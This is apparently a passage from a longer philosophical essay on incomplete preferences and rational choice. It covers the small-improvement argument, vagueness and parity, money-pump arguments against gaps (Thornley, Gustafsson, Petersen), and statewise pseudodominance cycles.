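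The test can mislead us in both directions. A gap may close because the person has made up their mind without discovering anything. We can check for this by having the person deliberate several times from different starting points. If there is a ranking to find, the attempts should tend towards the same answer, whereas an invented ranking is more likely to depend on which career came up first or how the person felt that morning. A gap may also stay open because the person has run out of ways to measure. Kaneko's agent could place some results between 0.7 and 0.9 but could not narrow that range with any number of digits, and its own comparisons would not show whether a better instrument existed.

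### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers have used small improvements to argue that some pairs of options have no correct ranking. Ronald de Sousa gave an early version in 1974. He imagined a married woman who hesitates over an offer of $1,000 to spend an adulterous weekend with him. If she were indifferent between the offer and her virtue, $1,500 should win her over, but she hesitates just as much. Joseph Raz gave another version in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and Ruth Chang's discussion in 1997 became a standard reference. For the egg and the album, the argument is as follows:

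1. Neither the egg nor the album is better than the other.
2. The egg with a dollar is better than the egg alone.
3. The egg with a dollar is not better than the album.
4. If the egg and the album were equally good, anything better than the egg would also be better than the album.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 imply that the egg and the album are not equally good, and premise 1 rules out the remaining possibilities.

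The argument also has a version about preferences, which concludes that a rational person may neither prefer one of two options nor be indifferent between them. Andreou (2024) reports in a note to *Preferences, Proxies, and Rationality* that Gustafsson and Espinoza raised an objection to this version in 2010 that might seem decisive, and that Carlson answered it in 2011. The objection was that the reasons for believing some of the premises conflict with the reasons for believing others, so nobody has good reason to believe them all together.

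Donald Regan thought that apparent gaps in value reflect ignorance. Suppose we have two sealed jars of coins and can't tell which contains more, even after adding a coin to one of them. The numbers of coins are still comparable. We may be in the same position with the egg and the album. If so, we can say only that we don't know which is better, and we aren't entitled to assert premises 1 and 3.

This reply needs something for us to be ignorant of, like the number of coins in the jars. Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences*, describes how nineteenth-century economists supposed that every good delivers some quantity of pleasure, so that one of any two goods delivers more or they deliver the same. Later economists gave up this psychology but kept the assumption that people can rank every pair of options, which in Mandler's view left them without a justification for it. He argues that when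 goods don't deliver amounts of a common benefit, people may be of several minds about how to trade them off, even when the choice is simple and they lack no information. Regan could say that we are ignorant of how much goodness each option has, since he followed G. E. Moore in treating goodness as a single simple property. Those who doubt that there is any such property will not be convinced by the comparison with jars.

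Chang replied to the appeal to ignorance with examples from taste. If you sip a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, you are about as well placed as anyone could be to say which tastes better to you. Thornley's ice-cream case has the same purpose. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint, and none between pistachio and mint choc chip, but prefer mint choc chip to mint. He thinks it is a strong claim that nobody with perfect information would have such a gap. That's fair, but tasting is imprecise. How much we enjoy a flavour varies from one spoonful to the next, and that variation may matter more than a few chocolate chips. The examples make ignorance a less natural explanation but don't rule it out.

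### Vagueness, parity and imprecision

John Broome explained apparent gaps differently in 1997, as cases of vagueness. Just as it can be unclear whether a man with thinning hair is bald, it can be unclear whether the egg is better than the album. On this view, Premise 1 is not simply true, because there is no definite answer.

Broome's argument can be illustrated with an accounting job that starts out clearly worse than the musician's job, and whose salary rises a dollar at a time until the job is clearly better. In between is a range of salaries where neither job seems better. This range presumably doesn't begin or end at an exact dollar, so its edges are vague. Suppose that in the middle of the range it is false that either job is better. Near the upper edge, it would then be false that music is better but indeterminate whether accounting is. Broome held that if the case for one option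 is stronger in this way, that option is better. But then accounting would definitely be better near the upper edge, which contradicts the indeterminacy there. He concluded that if the edges are vague, the whole range is. Erik Carlson, among others, finds Broome's principle doubtful. On that principle, any asymmetry between two claims is enough to make one of them true, which someone who believes in gaps has little reason to accept.

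Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl argue for a broader view in *The Case for Comparability* (2023), that comparisons in ordinary language never leave real gaps. On their view, if two things can be good to some degree, one is at least as good as the other, and the same holds for "tall", "creative" and any similar word. They think we need this principle to explain why certain everyday inferences are valid, and that vagueness explains much of the appeal of the usual counterexamples, including those in the small-improvement argument.

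Vagueness doesn't help the commenter as ignorance does, even though both replies allow "better" to be complete. If nothing settles which option is better, a more precise self has no answer to find. Some philosophers, notably Timothy Williamson, think that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't discover. On that view there is an answer, but a more precise self still couldn't find it. So the commenter needs Regan's explanation, in a form that allows further measurement to reduce our ignorance. Chang also doubts that vagueness is the right model. If someone is a borderline case of baldness, we can toss a coin to decide whether to call him bald, and no further question seems to remain. But someone who chose between careers by declaring one better would not usually feel that this had resolved the question.

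Chang herself argues that the options are comparable. She asks us to compare Mozart with a very bad sculptor called Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative. We then improve the sculptor in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang thinks that no such step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Since neither seems better and a small improvement wouldn't decide the matter, she says they are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Critics can answer that the standard puzzles about vagueness have the same structure, since enough harmless-looking steps lead from a heap of sand to no heap.

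Derek Parfit reached a similar view in his later work. He thought that when two things differ greatly in kind, there may be no precise amount by which one is better, and they may be only imprecisely equal. In his view, this imprecision belongs to the values themselves and would remain even if we knew everything. Thornley's range of exchange rates expresses this idea in numbers, but its limits of 0.4 and 0.6 are exact, and it is hard to believe that anyone's judgment changes at exactly 0.6. A defender could let the limits be vague too, but Broome's argument would then apply to the gap.

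### If we ought to be precise

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, accepts for the sake of argument that rationality requires complete preferences, but denies that a person's real interests must therefore be precise. Defenders of completeness might hope to avoid these questions by making that inference, since the requirement implies that a person with gaps is making a mistake.

Thoma criticises preference purification, a project in welfare economics. Economists in this tradition find that people choose inconsistently, work out what consistent preferences they would have if they were rational, and use these to measure how well off people are by their own standards. Thoma asks us to imagine choosing between two flats at the same rent. Flat A is small and far from nature, but has a short commute and tasteful fixtures. Flat B is large and close to nature, but has a long commute and tacky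 fixtures. You might choose A after an annoying journey, and B in an estate agent's office with beautiful pictures of nature on the walls. What you care about may not determine how much extra space makes up for a longer commute. If you ought to have complete and stable preferences, you ought to settle on some ranking of the flats, but neither that requirement nor what you already care about need favour a particular one. Until you settle on a ranking, there is no precise level of welfare for the economist to measure.

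Thoma's argument applies to the commenter's more precise self. Even if an agent ought to complete its preferences, it doesn't follow that one completion is more accurate than another. She distinguishes two ways to complete them. You might refine your underlying desires, for instance by coming to weigh space against commuting at a definite rate. Your interests would then become precise, but only because you had changed them. Or you might keep your desires and adopt a fixed ranking to choose by. She thinks your welfare could then remain indeterminate even once you were perfectly consistent, because the ranking would contain detail that is missing from your desires.

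A supporter of purification could reply that we already have a consistent set of preferences beneath our muddled ones. Thoma grants that if there were such an "inner rational agent", a precise measure would be appropriate. But she finds this implausible as a general account. It would mean that some of our wavering between flats was weakness of will, acting against a judgement we had already made, and much of it doesn't seem to be like that. She adds that people sometimes infer the inner agent from the requirement to be consistent, which repeats the fallacy.

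We can still find a ranking where one exists. Thoma recommends considering a framework by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. It ranks one option above another when a person prefers it across different contexts, and leaves the two unranked when the preference changes without an identifiable mistake, such as a false belief. This is much like checking whether repeated deliberation converges. The framework has already yielded recommendations about default settings for pension plans, where Thoma thinks people's interests are fairly clear.

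### Gaps that began as shortcuts

Andreou, a philosopher at the University of Utah, argues that a bounded agent's gaps are not necessarily missing measurements, even though such agents often rely on proxies. A proxy is something an agent tracks because it is easier to recognise than the thing it stands in for, as tastiness might stand in for nutritional value. Subjective responses of this kind can be messy, and can leave an agent with incomplete or even circular preferences. A finer measure of nutrition would settle many cases that taste leaves undecided.

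However, Andreou holds that a perfectly rational agent may care about the proxy itself, rather than what it is a proxy for. Standard accounts of instrumental rationality don't specify which ends to have, so it isn't a mistake to want tasty food for its own sake. For an agent that does, measuring the vitamins more precisely won't show which of two dishes it prefers. She concludes that we can't dismiss incomplete preferences as always irrational, even for an ideal agent with no limits on its thinking. So a gap might come from limited computing power and still have no hidden ranking behind it.

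The commenter's best response is that many agents care about what the proxy stands for and would want to know when the proxy is misleading. We can often find out whether someone cares by telling them that it is. Someone who learns that a delicious berry is poisonous will stop wanting to eat it, and a more accurate sense of which berries are safe would serve them better by their own standards. But someone who learns that a dessert contains no nourishment may enjoy it as much as before, and a chemical analysis won't help them choose between it and another dessert.

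## Can an agent with gaps be traded into a loss?

An agent with gaps never has to go against its preferences in a single choice. Over a series of choices, however, it might accept every trade and still end up with something worse than it could have had. If such losses were unavoidable, even a gap with no underlying ranking would harm the agent, which would then have a reason other than accuracy to close it.

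### The two pumps

Suppose an agent holds the Fabergé egg and has a gap a few dollars wide between the egg and the wedding album. In the single-souring pump, which Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, the agent knows from the start that a trader will make two offers:

1. The agent can keep the egg, which ends the trading, or swap it for the album.
2. If it swapped, it can keep the album, or hand it back and pay a dollar for the egg.

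The agent has no preference between the egg and the album, so it may accept the first offer. It also has no preference between the album and the egg less a dollar, so it may accept the second. If it accepts both, it ends up with the egg it started with and a dollar less.

The single-sweetening pump begins with the same offer, but at the second step the trader offers the egg plus a dollar for the album. This time the agent loses out by refusing the first trade, since it ends up with only the egg when it could have had the egg and a dollar.

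Whether the agent loses out in either pump depends on how it chooses when it has no preference. If it tosses a coin, for example, it pays a dollar for nothing one time in four in the first pump and keeps the plain egg half the time in the second.

Wentworth once favoured a more cautious policy, under which an agent trades only for something it strictly prefers. This works in the first pump, because the agent never trades away the egg. It fails every time in the second pump, because the agent has to accept the album to reach the better egg. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth credits Nate Soares with changing his mind about the policy.

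Thornley's answer in the 2023 exchange was the Caprice Rule, adapted from Brian Weatherson's rule of the same name for agents with several probability functions. The agent compares whole plans instead of single trades. It rules out any plan if it prefers the result of another available plan, and picks freely among the rest. This rules out swapping twice in the first pump and keeping the plain egg in the second.

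| Way of choosing | Egg, album, egg less $1 | Egg, album, egg plus $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin across a gap | loses $1 a quarter of the time | misses the better egg by keeping the plain one half the time |
| Trade only for something preferred | keeps the egg | always keeps the plain egg |
| Caprice Rule | egg or album | album or egg plus $1 |

To follow the Caprice Rule in the first pump, an agent that has swapped the egg for the album must remember the egg when the second offer comes. In the second pump, it must know before its first choice that the better egg is coming.

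### Gustafsson's case against gaps

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson thinks a money pump can still show that gaps are irrational. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), he grants that the single-souring pump is "non-forcing", meaning the agent may go along with it but doesn't have to. He also grants that it is a poor way to make money, since the agent might stop at the album and leave the trader with an egg.

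However, he argues that an agent that does swap twice makes its mistake at the first swap. By the second, the agent can no longer get the plain egg and has no preference between the options that remain, so he thinks that swap can't be the mistake. This relies on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, on which the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. He also holds that whether the first swap is a mistake can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later, so it is a mistake even if the agent goes on to keep the album. Gustafsson concludes that a rational agent in this position keeps the egg as a precaution.

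This protects the agent from the first pump, but he then builds another that exploits the precaution. Suppose the gap is more than $2 wide in each direction. The agent holds the egg and gets up to four offers, one at a time, until it accepts one.

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

We can work out what the cautious agent does by reasoning backward from the last offer. At the fourth offer, the agent might either keep the egg or pay a dollar for the album. At the third, it accepts, because refusing risks paying a dollar for an album it could have had free, and can't lead to anything it prefers to the album. At the second, it chooses in effect between the egg less $2 and the album, and might choose either. At the first, refusing risks losing $2 instead of $1, and again can't lead to anything it prefers,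 so the agent accepts and pays $1 to keep its own egg. It could have kept the egg for nothing by refusing all four offers. If the agent's gaps persist through further small payments, Gustafsson says, the trader can add more rounds at the beginning and charge a large sum.

An agent following the Caprice Rule pays nothing here. It could end up with the egg or the album, with or without making a payment, and the rule permits only the outcomes without one. If the agent plans to keep the egg, it refuses all four offers. The plan matters at the fourth offer, where the agent has to keep the egg even though it doesn't prefer the egg to the album less a dollar.

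Gustafsson discusses this defence too, and argues that the agent has no reason to keep to its plan at that point. When the agent made the plan, the only objection to ending up with the album less a dollar was that it could have had the album free. It no longer can, so the objection no longer applies and changing course would not be irrational.

He may be right about that, but the agent has no reason to change course either. If it has a settled habit of keeping to its plans, it will avoid the loss without choosing anything it disprefers. Gustafsson acknowledges that the habit is consistent with Separability, and that only a rational requirement to have it would conflict with the principle. Less plausibly, he concludes that even someone who is certain they would stop at the album is irrational to swap the egg for it, although nothing they expect to happen is bad by their own preferences. I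 would sooner give up Separability than accept that. Thornley wants to predict what advanced agents will do, so he needs only agents that keep to their plans.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that agents with gaps lose much in practice. Gustafsson assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent into a loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely. He says his parallel argument against cyclic preferences isn't meant to show that they have bad effects in practice. The finite-precision argument is about what an agent forgoes, so it requires some account of which offers the agent will meet.

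### Keeping to a plan

Philosophers call the habit of making a plan and keeping to it resolute choice. It is a controversial defence of cyclic preferences, and comparing cyclic preferences with gaps shows why an agent with gaps gives up less by adopting it.

In an example of Gustafsson's, you like your coffee sweet, but you can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When you can't taste a difference, you prefer less sugar. But you can taste the difference between one lump and three. So you prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

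Suppose you hold the cup with one lump. A trader first offers to end the trading and let you keep it for a small fee. If you refuse, you can swap it for the cup with two lumps, and if you refuse that, for the cup with three. You would accept the third offer, since you prefer three lumps to one. Expecting this, you would accept the second, since you prefer two lumps to three. Expecting that, you pay the fee, since you prefer one lump to two even after paying. You could have kept your cup for free by refusing every offer, but you would then have had to turn down the three-lump cup at the last step, even though you prefer it to your own.

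Under Thornley's policy, an agent with gaps won't choose anything it disprefers to an option it has already turned down. Suppose it turns down A and then chooses between B and C. The policy will never force it to take C when it prefers B, at least if the agent satisfies three assumptions that Thornley sets out in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*: its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

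That would happen only if the agent preferred A to B, so that the policy ruled B out. But if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C by transitivity. Both later options would then be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would have taken A at the first step. So if such an agent reaches the second step, the policy never makes it act against a strict preference. The argument extends to longer series.

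Levy argues in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that cyclic preferences are defective even before any trading begins. Whatever someone with such preferences chooses, they would rather have one of the alternatives, and in his view the fact that they can be exploited is only a sign of this. An agent with gaps doesn't have the same defect. Offered the egg, the album, and the egg minus a dollar, it can take either of the first two without preferring another option.

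### Petersen's result

Petersen (2023) proves a more general result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences permit but don't require it. An agent that is both unexploitable and opportunistic is invulnerable.

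The result depends on a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent rules out any available plan that it likes less than another, and any that it regards as exactly equal to a plan already ruled out. Among the plans that remain, it may pick any that was not worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier step. This last condition only breaks ties, so the rule never requires the agent to choose against its preferences.

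The agent's preferences needn't be fully transitive. They must contain no cycle in which the agent weakly prefers each option to the next and strictly prefers at least one. Economists call this Suzumura consistency, and it holds exactly when the preferences have a completion that is also transitive. The preferences must also stay the same while the agent is choosing. Petersen then considers several ways of looking ahead:

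- An agent that doesn't look ahead can't be forced into a loss when there is no uncertainty, but it might still drift into one.
- An agent that picks its favourite plan afresh at each step is invulnerable. If there is uncertainty, the probability of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
- An agent that predicts its own later choices is invulnerable even without that restriction.
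- A resolute agent is invulnerable because it carries out a plan that was acceptable at the start.

Gustafsson's cautious agent also predicts its later choices but ends up paying. The third case doesn't contradict this, because the two agents treat ties differently. Gustafsson's agent worries about everything it might do at a later tie. Petersen's agent splits the problem into versions, one for each way of resolving the tie, solves each separately, and picks its favourite solution. In the single-souring pump, the agent keeps the album at the second step in one version and buys back the egg in the other. In the first version it can choose the egg or the album, and in the second it keeps the egg. It never pays the dollar, because it can count on itself to follow the solution it picked.

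One objection is that an agent protected in this way has effectively completed its preferences. This matters because Gustafsson argues that if an agent has to revise its gaps to escape a pump, the pump has shown that the gaps were irrational. Wentworth objected in a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that the agent chooses a plan at the beginning and then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replied that the agent could choose differently if it faced the same options again. Given the egg, the egg with a dollar and the album, it might pick the album today and the egg with a dollar tomorrow.

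Both points seem correct to me. Nobody could tell from a single run that the agent had gaps, since a complete ranking would explain the same moves. But if an agent swaps the egg for the album, swaps back, and then declines the album with a dollar added, the sweetening test shows that its preferences are incomplete. Thornley gave a pattern like this in the exchange. The Caprice Rule permits the pattern because the agent ends with the egg and doesn't prefer any other available option to the egg.

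Petersen also shows a limit on how far the rule can settle an agent's choices when options turn up that the agent had never considered. If the options sort into groups, so that the agent can compare any two within a group and none across groups, then at least one option from each group remains open to free choice. This result helps less with the egg and the album than it appears to, because those options don't sort into separate groups. Most people can't compare the egg with the album, but they can compare the egg plus a million dollars with either one. The same problem arises for any options whose gaps close when the sweetening is large enough, as gaps from limited precision usually do.

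### What memory saves

All these defences require abilities that a bounded agent may lack. Suppose first that it can't remember what it has turned down.

One pass through the single-souring pump costs at most the width of the gap, because the album must be unranked against both the original egg and the soured one. For an agent that knows the values of the egg and the album only to within $10 each, the most it can lose is about $20 if it starts with an egg already sweetened by $10, and about $10 if it starts with the plain egg. The single-sweetening pump has the same limit if the sweetened egg is unranked against the album. An agent that keeps the plain egg misses far more if the trader would later have added a million dollars to it, but it does so because it didn't look ahead, and an agent that ranked the egg above the album could make the same mistake.

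If the agent has no memory, the trader can repeat the same trades. The agent swaps the egg for the album, pays 50 cents to swap back, and then does both again. The money it has already lost is gone whichever item it holds, so both options worsen by the same amount and the gap between them remains. After 10,000 rounds, the agent has lost $5,000. If it tosses a coin over each trade, it will refuse about half of them, but the trader can repeat a refused offer a moment later, so the same loss takes about 40,000 offers instead of 20,000.

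An agent that remembered turning down the egg for the album would have stopped this in the first round, without losing anything. It prefers the egg to the same egg less 50 cents, so it would have refused to buy the egg back.

Finer preferences are a much less effective defence. After closer examination narrowed its gap to $4, the agent still can't rank the two items if the trader adds between $3 and $7 to the egg. The trader can therefore add $5. The agent swaps the album for the egg and the $5, then hands both back with 50 cents to recover the album. The trader gets the $5 back every time, and 10,000 rounds still cost the agent $5,000. This series stops working only when the gap is narrower than 50 cents, and the trader can then charge 10 cents a round and take the same $5,000 in 50,000 rounds. Until the gap closes completely, extra precision can increase the number of rounds the trader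 needs, but it doesn't limit the total loss.

The agent also needs fairly little memory. It doesn't have to record every offer, because if it prefers one rejected option to another, the better one rules out everything that the worse one does. After any number of rounds with the egg and the album, it needs at most two entries, one for the best version of each. An agent that deals in many goods it can't rank against each other needs more. If it has room for only 20 entries and drops the oldest first, a patient trader can push out the egg's entry with 20 offers of stamps and teapots, then return to the egg. Even so, each entry is a short description of an option, while narrowing a gap to a few cents could require expert valuations of both items.

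A third possibility is for the agent to complete its preferences roughly, which requires neither a record nor a better valuation. Gustafsson compares a complete set of preferences to a pocket calculator, which stores a small procedure for adding numbers rather than the sum of every pair. He thinks completeness likewise requires only a procedure that would rank any two options if the agent compared them. This is a good answer to the worry that limited minds can't hold enough rankings. Even a crude procedure would do. If the agent valued both items at $505, it would refuse to pay 50 cents to swap one for the other. So the danger of repeated trades is a reason to have some way of keeping track of losses, whether a memory or a rough completion, but it is a weak argument for greater precision.

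A policy that relies on memory can also fail when the agent is surprised. Suppose the agent turned down the egg with a dollar because it expected to keep the album, and then a thief took the album and the dollar. Only the plain egg is left, and the agent likes it less than an option it has turned down. Under Thornley's policy, it would refuse the egg and have nothing. His proof avoids such cases by assuming that the agent knows what is coming. A bounded agent often won't know, so it must be allowed to drop the policy when no remaining option satisfies the policy.

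### Losses too small to notice

The agent with an egg and an album notices every 50 cents it pays. The threshold agent is in a worse position because it overlooks differences of up to $5. A trader can swap its $500 item for one worth $496, then swap that for one worth $492, and so on. The agent has no preference at any step, and after 125 trades it could have nothing.

An agent can avoid most of this loss by remembering the $500 item it started with and comparing each offer with it. It will accept the item worth $496 but refuse the one worth $492, which it can tell is worse than the original. It loses $4, and no series of such trades could cost it more than $5. Comparing each offer only with the item it currently holds wouldn't protect it, because the two would always be too close in value for it to tell which is better. By its own preferences, the agent has lost nothing, because it doesn't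 prefer the $500 item to the $496 one.

The agent might even avoid the $4 loss by inferring that the $500 and $496 items differ, since it can tell the $492 item from the $500 one but not from the $496 one. Gustafsson points out that we can tell cups of coffee apart in the same way.

The rounding agent doesn't need a memory to limit its losses. If it records values in $10 cells, a trader can take it from $509 down to $500, because both values fall in the same cell. The agent refuses to go down to $499, which falls in a lower cell, so it loses less than $10 in total. Coarse preferences alone therefore don't make an agent ruinously exploitable. The threshold agent is exposed because its lack of preference isn't transitive.

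Warren Quinn described a more troubling chain in 1990. A person, whom philosophers call the self-torturer, wears a device that causes pain, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never move back down. He can barely feel the difference between neighbouring settings, if at all, so he always prefers to take the money. But at setting 1,000 he would be in such agony that he would gladly give up his fortune to return to 0.

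Remembering only setting 0 wouldn't help him much. He would stop only when the next setting would leave him worse off than when he started, and by then he would have passed many settings he would have liked better. If he remembered every setting, he could stop sooner, just before the first one that he disprefers to some earlier one. Suppose that, considering pain and money together, he disprefers setting 160 to setting 100, but disprefers no setting below 160 to an earlier one. He would then stop at 159.

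However, he would have to turn down $10,000 and a setting he prefers. His preferences run in a circle, so any plan to stop must override one of them. If the payment had been small enough that he had no preference between neighbouring settings, stopping would not have gone against anything he wanted. Because his preferences are cyclic and not merely incomplete, his case does not show what gaps alone can do.

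Andreou argues in *Choosing Well* that rationality can require someone to go against their preferences in this way. She thinks we need categories such as "good" and "terrible" to explain why the last setting is the wrong place to end up. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, replies that preferences may be enough if we judge the whole series of choices. A setting with little pain and a good deal of money is better than the last setting and better than anything the last setting is better than. A rule that excludes every option outdone in this way would exclude the agonising end of the scale, although at some point the person would still have to refuse a move they prefer.

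Thoma notes that many decision theorists reject such rules because they think rationality applies only to an agent at a single moment. Gustafsson's Separability principle has a similar effect, because it treats rejected options as irrelevant. An agent without memory has to choose this way, but it isn't obvious why rationality should require an agent with memory to ignore what it remembers.

### Trades the agent doesn't know about

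Memory doesn't help in the single-sweetening pump if the agent can't foresee the second offer. It might keep the egg without knowing that taking the album would have led to the egg with a dollar. Thornley argued in the exchange that this puts no pressure on the agent to complete its preferences. If the agent knows about the series of trades, it can avoid the loss by following the Caprice Rule, and if it doesn't, missing the dollar can't give it a reason to change. He compared this to not buying a lottery ticket that you didn't know would win.

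Complete preferences wouldn't reliably have helped either, because the problem was that the agent didn't know about the second offer. Petersen points out that an agent exactly indifferent between the egg and the album could also keep the egg, and would regret it on learning about that offer.

Still, the second half of the dilemma may prove too much, because it also applies to a short-sighted agent with cyclic preferences. Such an agent could go round its cycle paying a small fee each time, content with every trade and unaware of the pattern. It would have no reason to change either, but few people would take this as a defence of its preferences. An agent can also discover its total loss without having noticed the individual losses. The agent that paid 50 cents 10,000 times may remember none of the trades, but it can read its bank balance. If it works out what happened, it has a good reason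 to act, and the easiest remedy is probably to start recording what it turns down.

The dilemma also leaves out the most common case, in which the agent knows a better offer might come but can't tell whether it will.

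## Is it irrational to pass up a chance of improvement across a gap?

Thornley and the commenter disagreed about whether an agent with a gap between A and B could reasonably keep A rather than swap it for B. The swap would bring a 50 per cent chance of a later offer of A+, which the agent would accept.

### Comparing results state by state

The commenter compared what the agent ends up with in each state of the world:

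| Choice | The offer comes | No offer comes |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | A+ | B |
| Keep | A | A |

Swapping is better in the first state and not worse in the second, by the agent's own preferences. The commenter also expected to regret ending up with A when they could have had A+, even if they couldn't compare A and B. Someone who swapped and ended up with B would have no similar regret, because they don't prefer A to B.

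Thornley replied by separating two relations between lotteries. One lottery statewise dominates another if its result is at least as preferred in every state and strictly preferred in some state. It statewise pseudodominates the other if the same is true except that some states may have a gap between the two results. Swapping pseudodominates keeping A but doesn't dominate it, because there is a gap between B and A when no offer comes.

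He expects advanced agents to prefer any lottery that statewise dominates another. An agent that turned down such a lottery would pass up something at least as good in every respect it cares about. A lottery that only pseudodominates another may be worse in some of those respects. For example, the musician's job may pay far less than the accountant's, which counts against it even if the agent can't rank the two jobs overall.

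### Comparing whole lotteries

Thornley holds that the agent should compare A with the whole lottery it gets by swapping, including the probabilities. The commenter objected that this gives the agent a new preference about the lottery, on top of its preferences about final results. If agents could have any preferences about lotteries, no one could use final results to show that they had made a mistake. Thornley answered that the agent's preferences between lotteries depend only on the possible results and their probabilities.

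Two utility functions show how this can work. The agent prefers one option to another only if both functions score it higher.

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 |
| A+ | 11 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 10 |
| 50% chance of A+, otherwise B | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 5% chance of A+, otherwise B | 6.25 | 9.85 |

Both functions put A+ above A, but the first puts A and A+ above B, and the second puts them below B. The last row is the lottery from Thornley's career example. The first function scores it at 0.05 × 11 + 0.95 × 6 = 6.25, well below A's 10. The second scores it at 0.05 × 7 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.85, well above A's 6. So the agent can't rank the lottery against A, for the same reason it can't rank B against A. It still has no preference when the chance of A+ rises to 50 per cent, because both functions then score the lottery at 8.5, which is below A on the first and above A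 on the second.

The agent prefers to swap when the chance of A+ is above 80 per cent, and keeping A would then be a mistake by its own standards. If *q* is that chance, swapping has the higher expected value on the first function when 11*q* + 6(1 − *q*) is more than 10, which means that *q* must be more than 0.8. On the second function, swapping has the higher expected value at any chance. On the commenter's view, the agent ought to swap even when the chance is one in a million.

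### A circle of preferences

Thornley also argued that an agent that always preferred the pseudodominant lottery would have cyclic preferences. The commenter suspected him of changing which result went with which state from one comparison to the next. We can check this by fixing the states with a single coin toss:

| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B |
| 2 | B- | A+ |
| 3 | A | A |
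| 4 | A- | B+ |

Assume that the gap between A and B survives these small changes to either of them.

- Prospect 1 pseudodominates prospect 2, because B is better than B- on heads and there is a gap between B and A+ on tails.
- Prospect 2 pseudodominates prospect 3, because there is a gap on heads and A+ is better than A on tails.
- Prospect 3 pseudodominates prospect 4, because A is better than A- on heads and there is a gap on tails.
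- Prospect 4 pseudodominates prospect 1, because there is a gap on heads and B+ is better than B on tails.

The states stay the same throughout, so Thornley was right. An agent that followed the commenter's principle would prefer each prospect to the next and the last to the first.

This would also expose the agent to a money pump. Suppose each plus or minus is worth a dollar and the gap is several dollars wide. Before the coin toss, a trader charges the agent 50 cents to move from prospect 1 to prospect 4, then 50 cents each to move to prospects 3, 2 and 1. The agent prefers every trade even after paying, because in one of the two states it gains a dollar for its 50 cents. It ends up with B, as it began, and has lost $2, which is more than the $1 the principle was meant to stop agents with gaps from missing out on.

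The appeal to regret has the same problem. If the agent can choose any of the four prospects, then whichever it picks, in some state another choice would have given it something it prefers. It can't avoid the risk of regret, so running that risk can't always be irrational.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give a cycle that needs only A, A+ and B. The three states are equally likely:

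| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A+ | B | A |
| Second | A | A+ | B |
| Third | B | A | A+ |

The first gamble pseudodominates the second, the second the third, and the third the first. Yet all three give the same one-in-three chance of each result, so an agent that cares only about its chances of getting each result has no reason to prefer one gamble to another.

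Francis and Gustafsson trace the principle to the idea that we should care about final results, and so should count a state as neutral when we have no preference between its results. The commenter's argument rests on the same idea. But counting a gap as neutral amounts to treating it as a tie, and the cycle arises because gaps don't behave like ties.

Francis and Gustafsson argue that the money pumps against gaps need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences. This is their reply to the objection that they can't dismiss cyclic preferences so easily, since the usual argument against them is a money pump and gaps face money pumps too. An agent with gaps can also keep to a plan more easily than one with cyclic preferences, since it never has to choose against a strict preference.

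### Two closed boxes

In 2010, the philosopher Caspar Hare described a related problem, now known as opaque sweetening. A fair coin toss determines which of two closed boxes contains A and which contains B. The right-hand box also contains a dollar. You may take one box, and Hare asks whether rationality requires you to take the right-hand one.

If A is on the right, you are choosing between A+ and B. If B is on the right, you are choosing between B+ and A. You have no preference in either state, so the right-hand box doesn't even pseudodominate the left. But it has higher expected utility on both of our utility functions. If B+ scores 7 and 11, the right-hand box is worth (11 + 7) / 2 = 9 on each function, and the left-hand box is worth 8.

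So comparing results state by state gives the dollar no weight in the two-box case, where both functions rank the box with the dollar higher, but makes it decisive in Thornley's example, where the functions rank the options differently. Both boxes give equal chances of A and B, so the hard comparison cancels out and only the dollar is left. In Thornley's example, swapping A for a lottery that mostly gives B leaves the hard comparison in place.

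Hare considered two answers and leaned towards the first, prospectism. Under prospectism, you may choose an option only if some completion of your preferences gives it the highest expected utility. Every completion puts A+ above A and B+ above B, so you must take the right-hand box. Under the second, deferentialism, you may take either box, because you would have no preference between them if you could see inside, and you may share the attitude of your better-informed self.

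Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, also think that you may take either box. They argue that decision theory should allow for gaps partly because people can perform only so many computations in a lifetime, and there are infinitely many possible outcomes to keep in a coherent order. They call an action "competitive" if, in every state, its result is no worse than that of any alternative. They propose that any theory for such agents should satisfy a principle they call Competitiveness, which is that choosing a competitive action is always permissible. Both boxes are competitive, so prospectism violates the principle.

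They also mention a stronger version, which requires you to choose a competitive action if some of the available actions are competitive and others aren't. This would support the commenter, because swapping is competitive and keeping A isn't. The stronger version doesn't restrict your choice when all four prospects in Thornley's cycle are available, since none of them is competitive. But it still leads you to choose in a circle when the prospects are available two at a time.

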